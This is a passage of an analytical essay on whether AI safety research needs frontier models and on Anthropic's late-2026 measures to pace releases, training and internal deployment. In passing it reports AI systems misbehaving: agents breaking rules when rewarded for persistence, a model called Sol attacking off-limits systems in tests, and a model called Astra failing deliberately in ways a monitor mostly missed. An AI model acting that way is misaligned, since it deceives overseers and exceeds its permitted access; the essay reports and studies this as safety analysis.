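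Yudkowsky and Soares argue persuasively that a good result can prove little. Their case is weaker if they mean that present models teach us almost nothing. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face agents that rewarding persistence can lead models to break rules, and that lesson probably applies to more capable models too, though there may be many others still to learn. Their argument also has little bearing on misuse, because a criminal with a model like Astra is a problem whether or not Astra resembles a superintelligence.

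### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Anthropic's 2023 reasons for working at the frontier combine questions that need the newest model with questions that don't.

Safeguards have to be tested on the model they will be used with. A monitor that worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's deliberate failures, and Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than the model before it. Tests on an older model could not have revealed either problem. The same classifier can also be adequate for one model and inadequate for a more capable one, because the answers it mistakenly lets through are more useful.

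Other questions are easier to study on an older model, especially one that misbehaves often. Suppose researchers want to know whether a change in training halves the rate at which a model attacks off-limits systems. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, they would need about 50 tests of each version if the original rate were 56%, as Sol's is, but nearly 4,700 if it were 1%. They would learn nothing about what makes the behaviour more or less common from a model that never attacks such systems in testing. They would still have to check results from the older model on newer ones, but they could do most of the work on the older model.

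Once a developer has built a model, someone has to test its safeguards on that model, but this is no reason to build a more capable one. Safety researchers also don't have to work for the developer to do this testing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

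Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its strategy of doing safety work at the frontier could speed up the spread of dangerous technology. In November 2026, Amodei added that a company sets a better example to the industry when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set that example from second place. This seems right for research. A researcher six months behind the frontier can't test the latest safeguards, but can still study most of the questions about causes.

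### How developers act on the distinction

Developers now take precautions for both reasons, and often announce them together. Anthropic's announcements of November 30, 2026, are the clearest example.

Anthropic has treated new models as dangerous themselves because they could be misused. Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety measures keep up with development. The pause covers new models, so Anthropic evidently thinks the same classifiers are good enough for those it has already released.

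Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Customers couldn't misuse the model because they didn't have access to it, so this precaution makes most sense if Anthropic considered the model's own actions, or misuse by insiders, a present risk.

The best-known measure, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, concerns a system that doesn't exist yet. Some news reports treated this delay and the pause in releases as one measure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security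 work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Critics who care most about later systems were unimpressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks the figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many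 years of slower progress, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when, in Häggström's view, the driver should stop.

These criticisms are about how much time the measures gain before more dangerous systems arrive, which is a poor way to judge the pause in releases. Customers can't misuse a model that Anthropic hasn't released, even if the pause doesn't delay the next generation. The pause offers no protection if someone steals the weights, but Anthropic has separately tightened its internal security to make theft harder.
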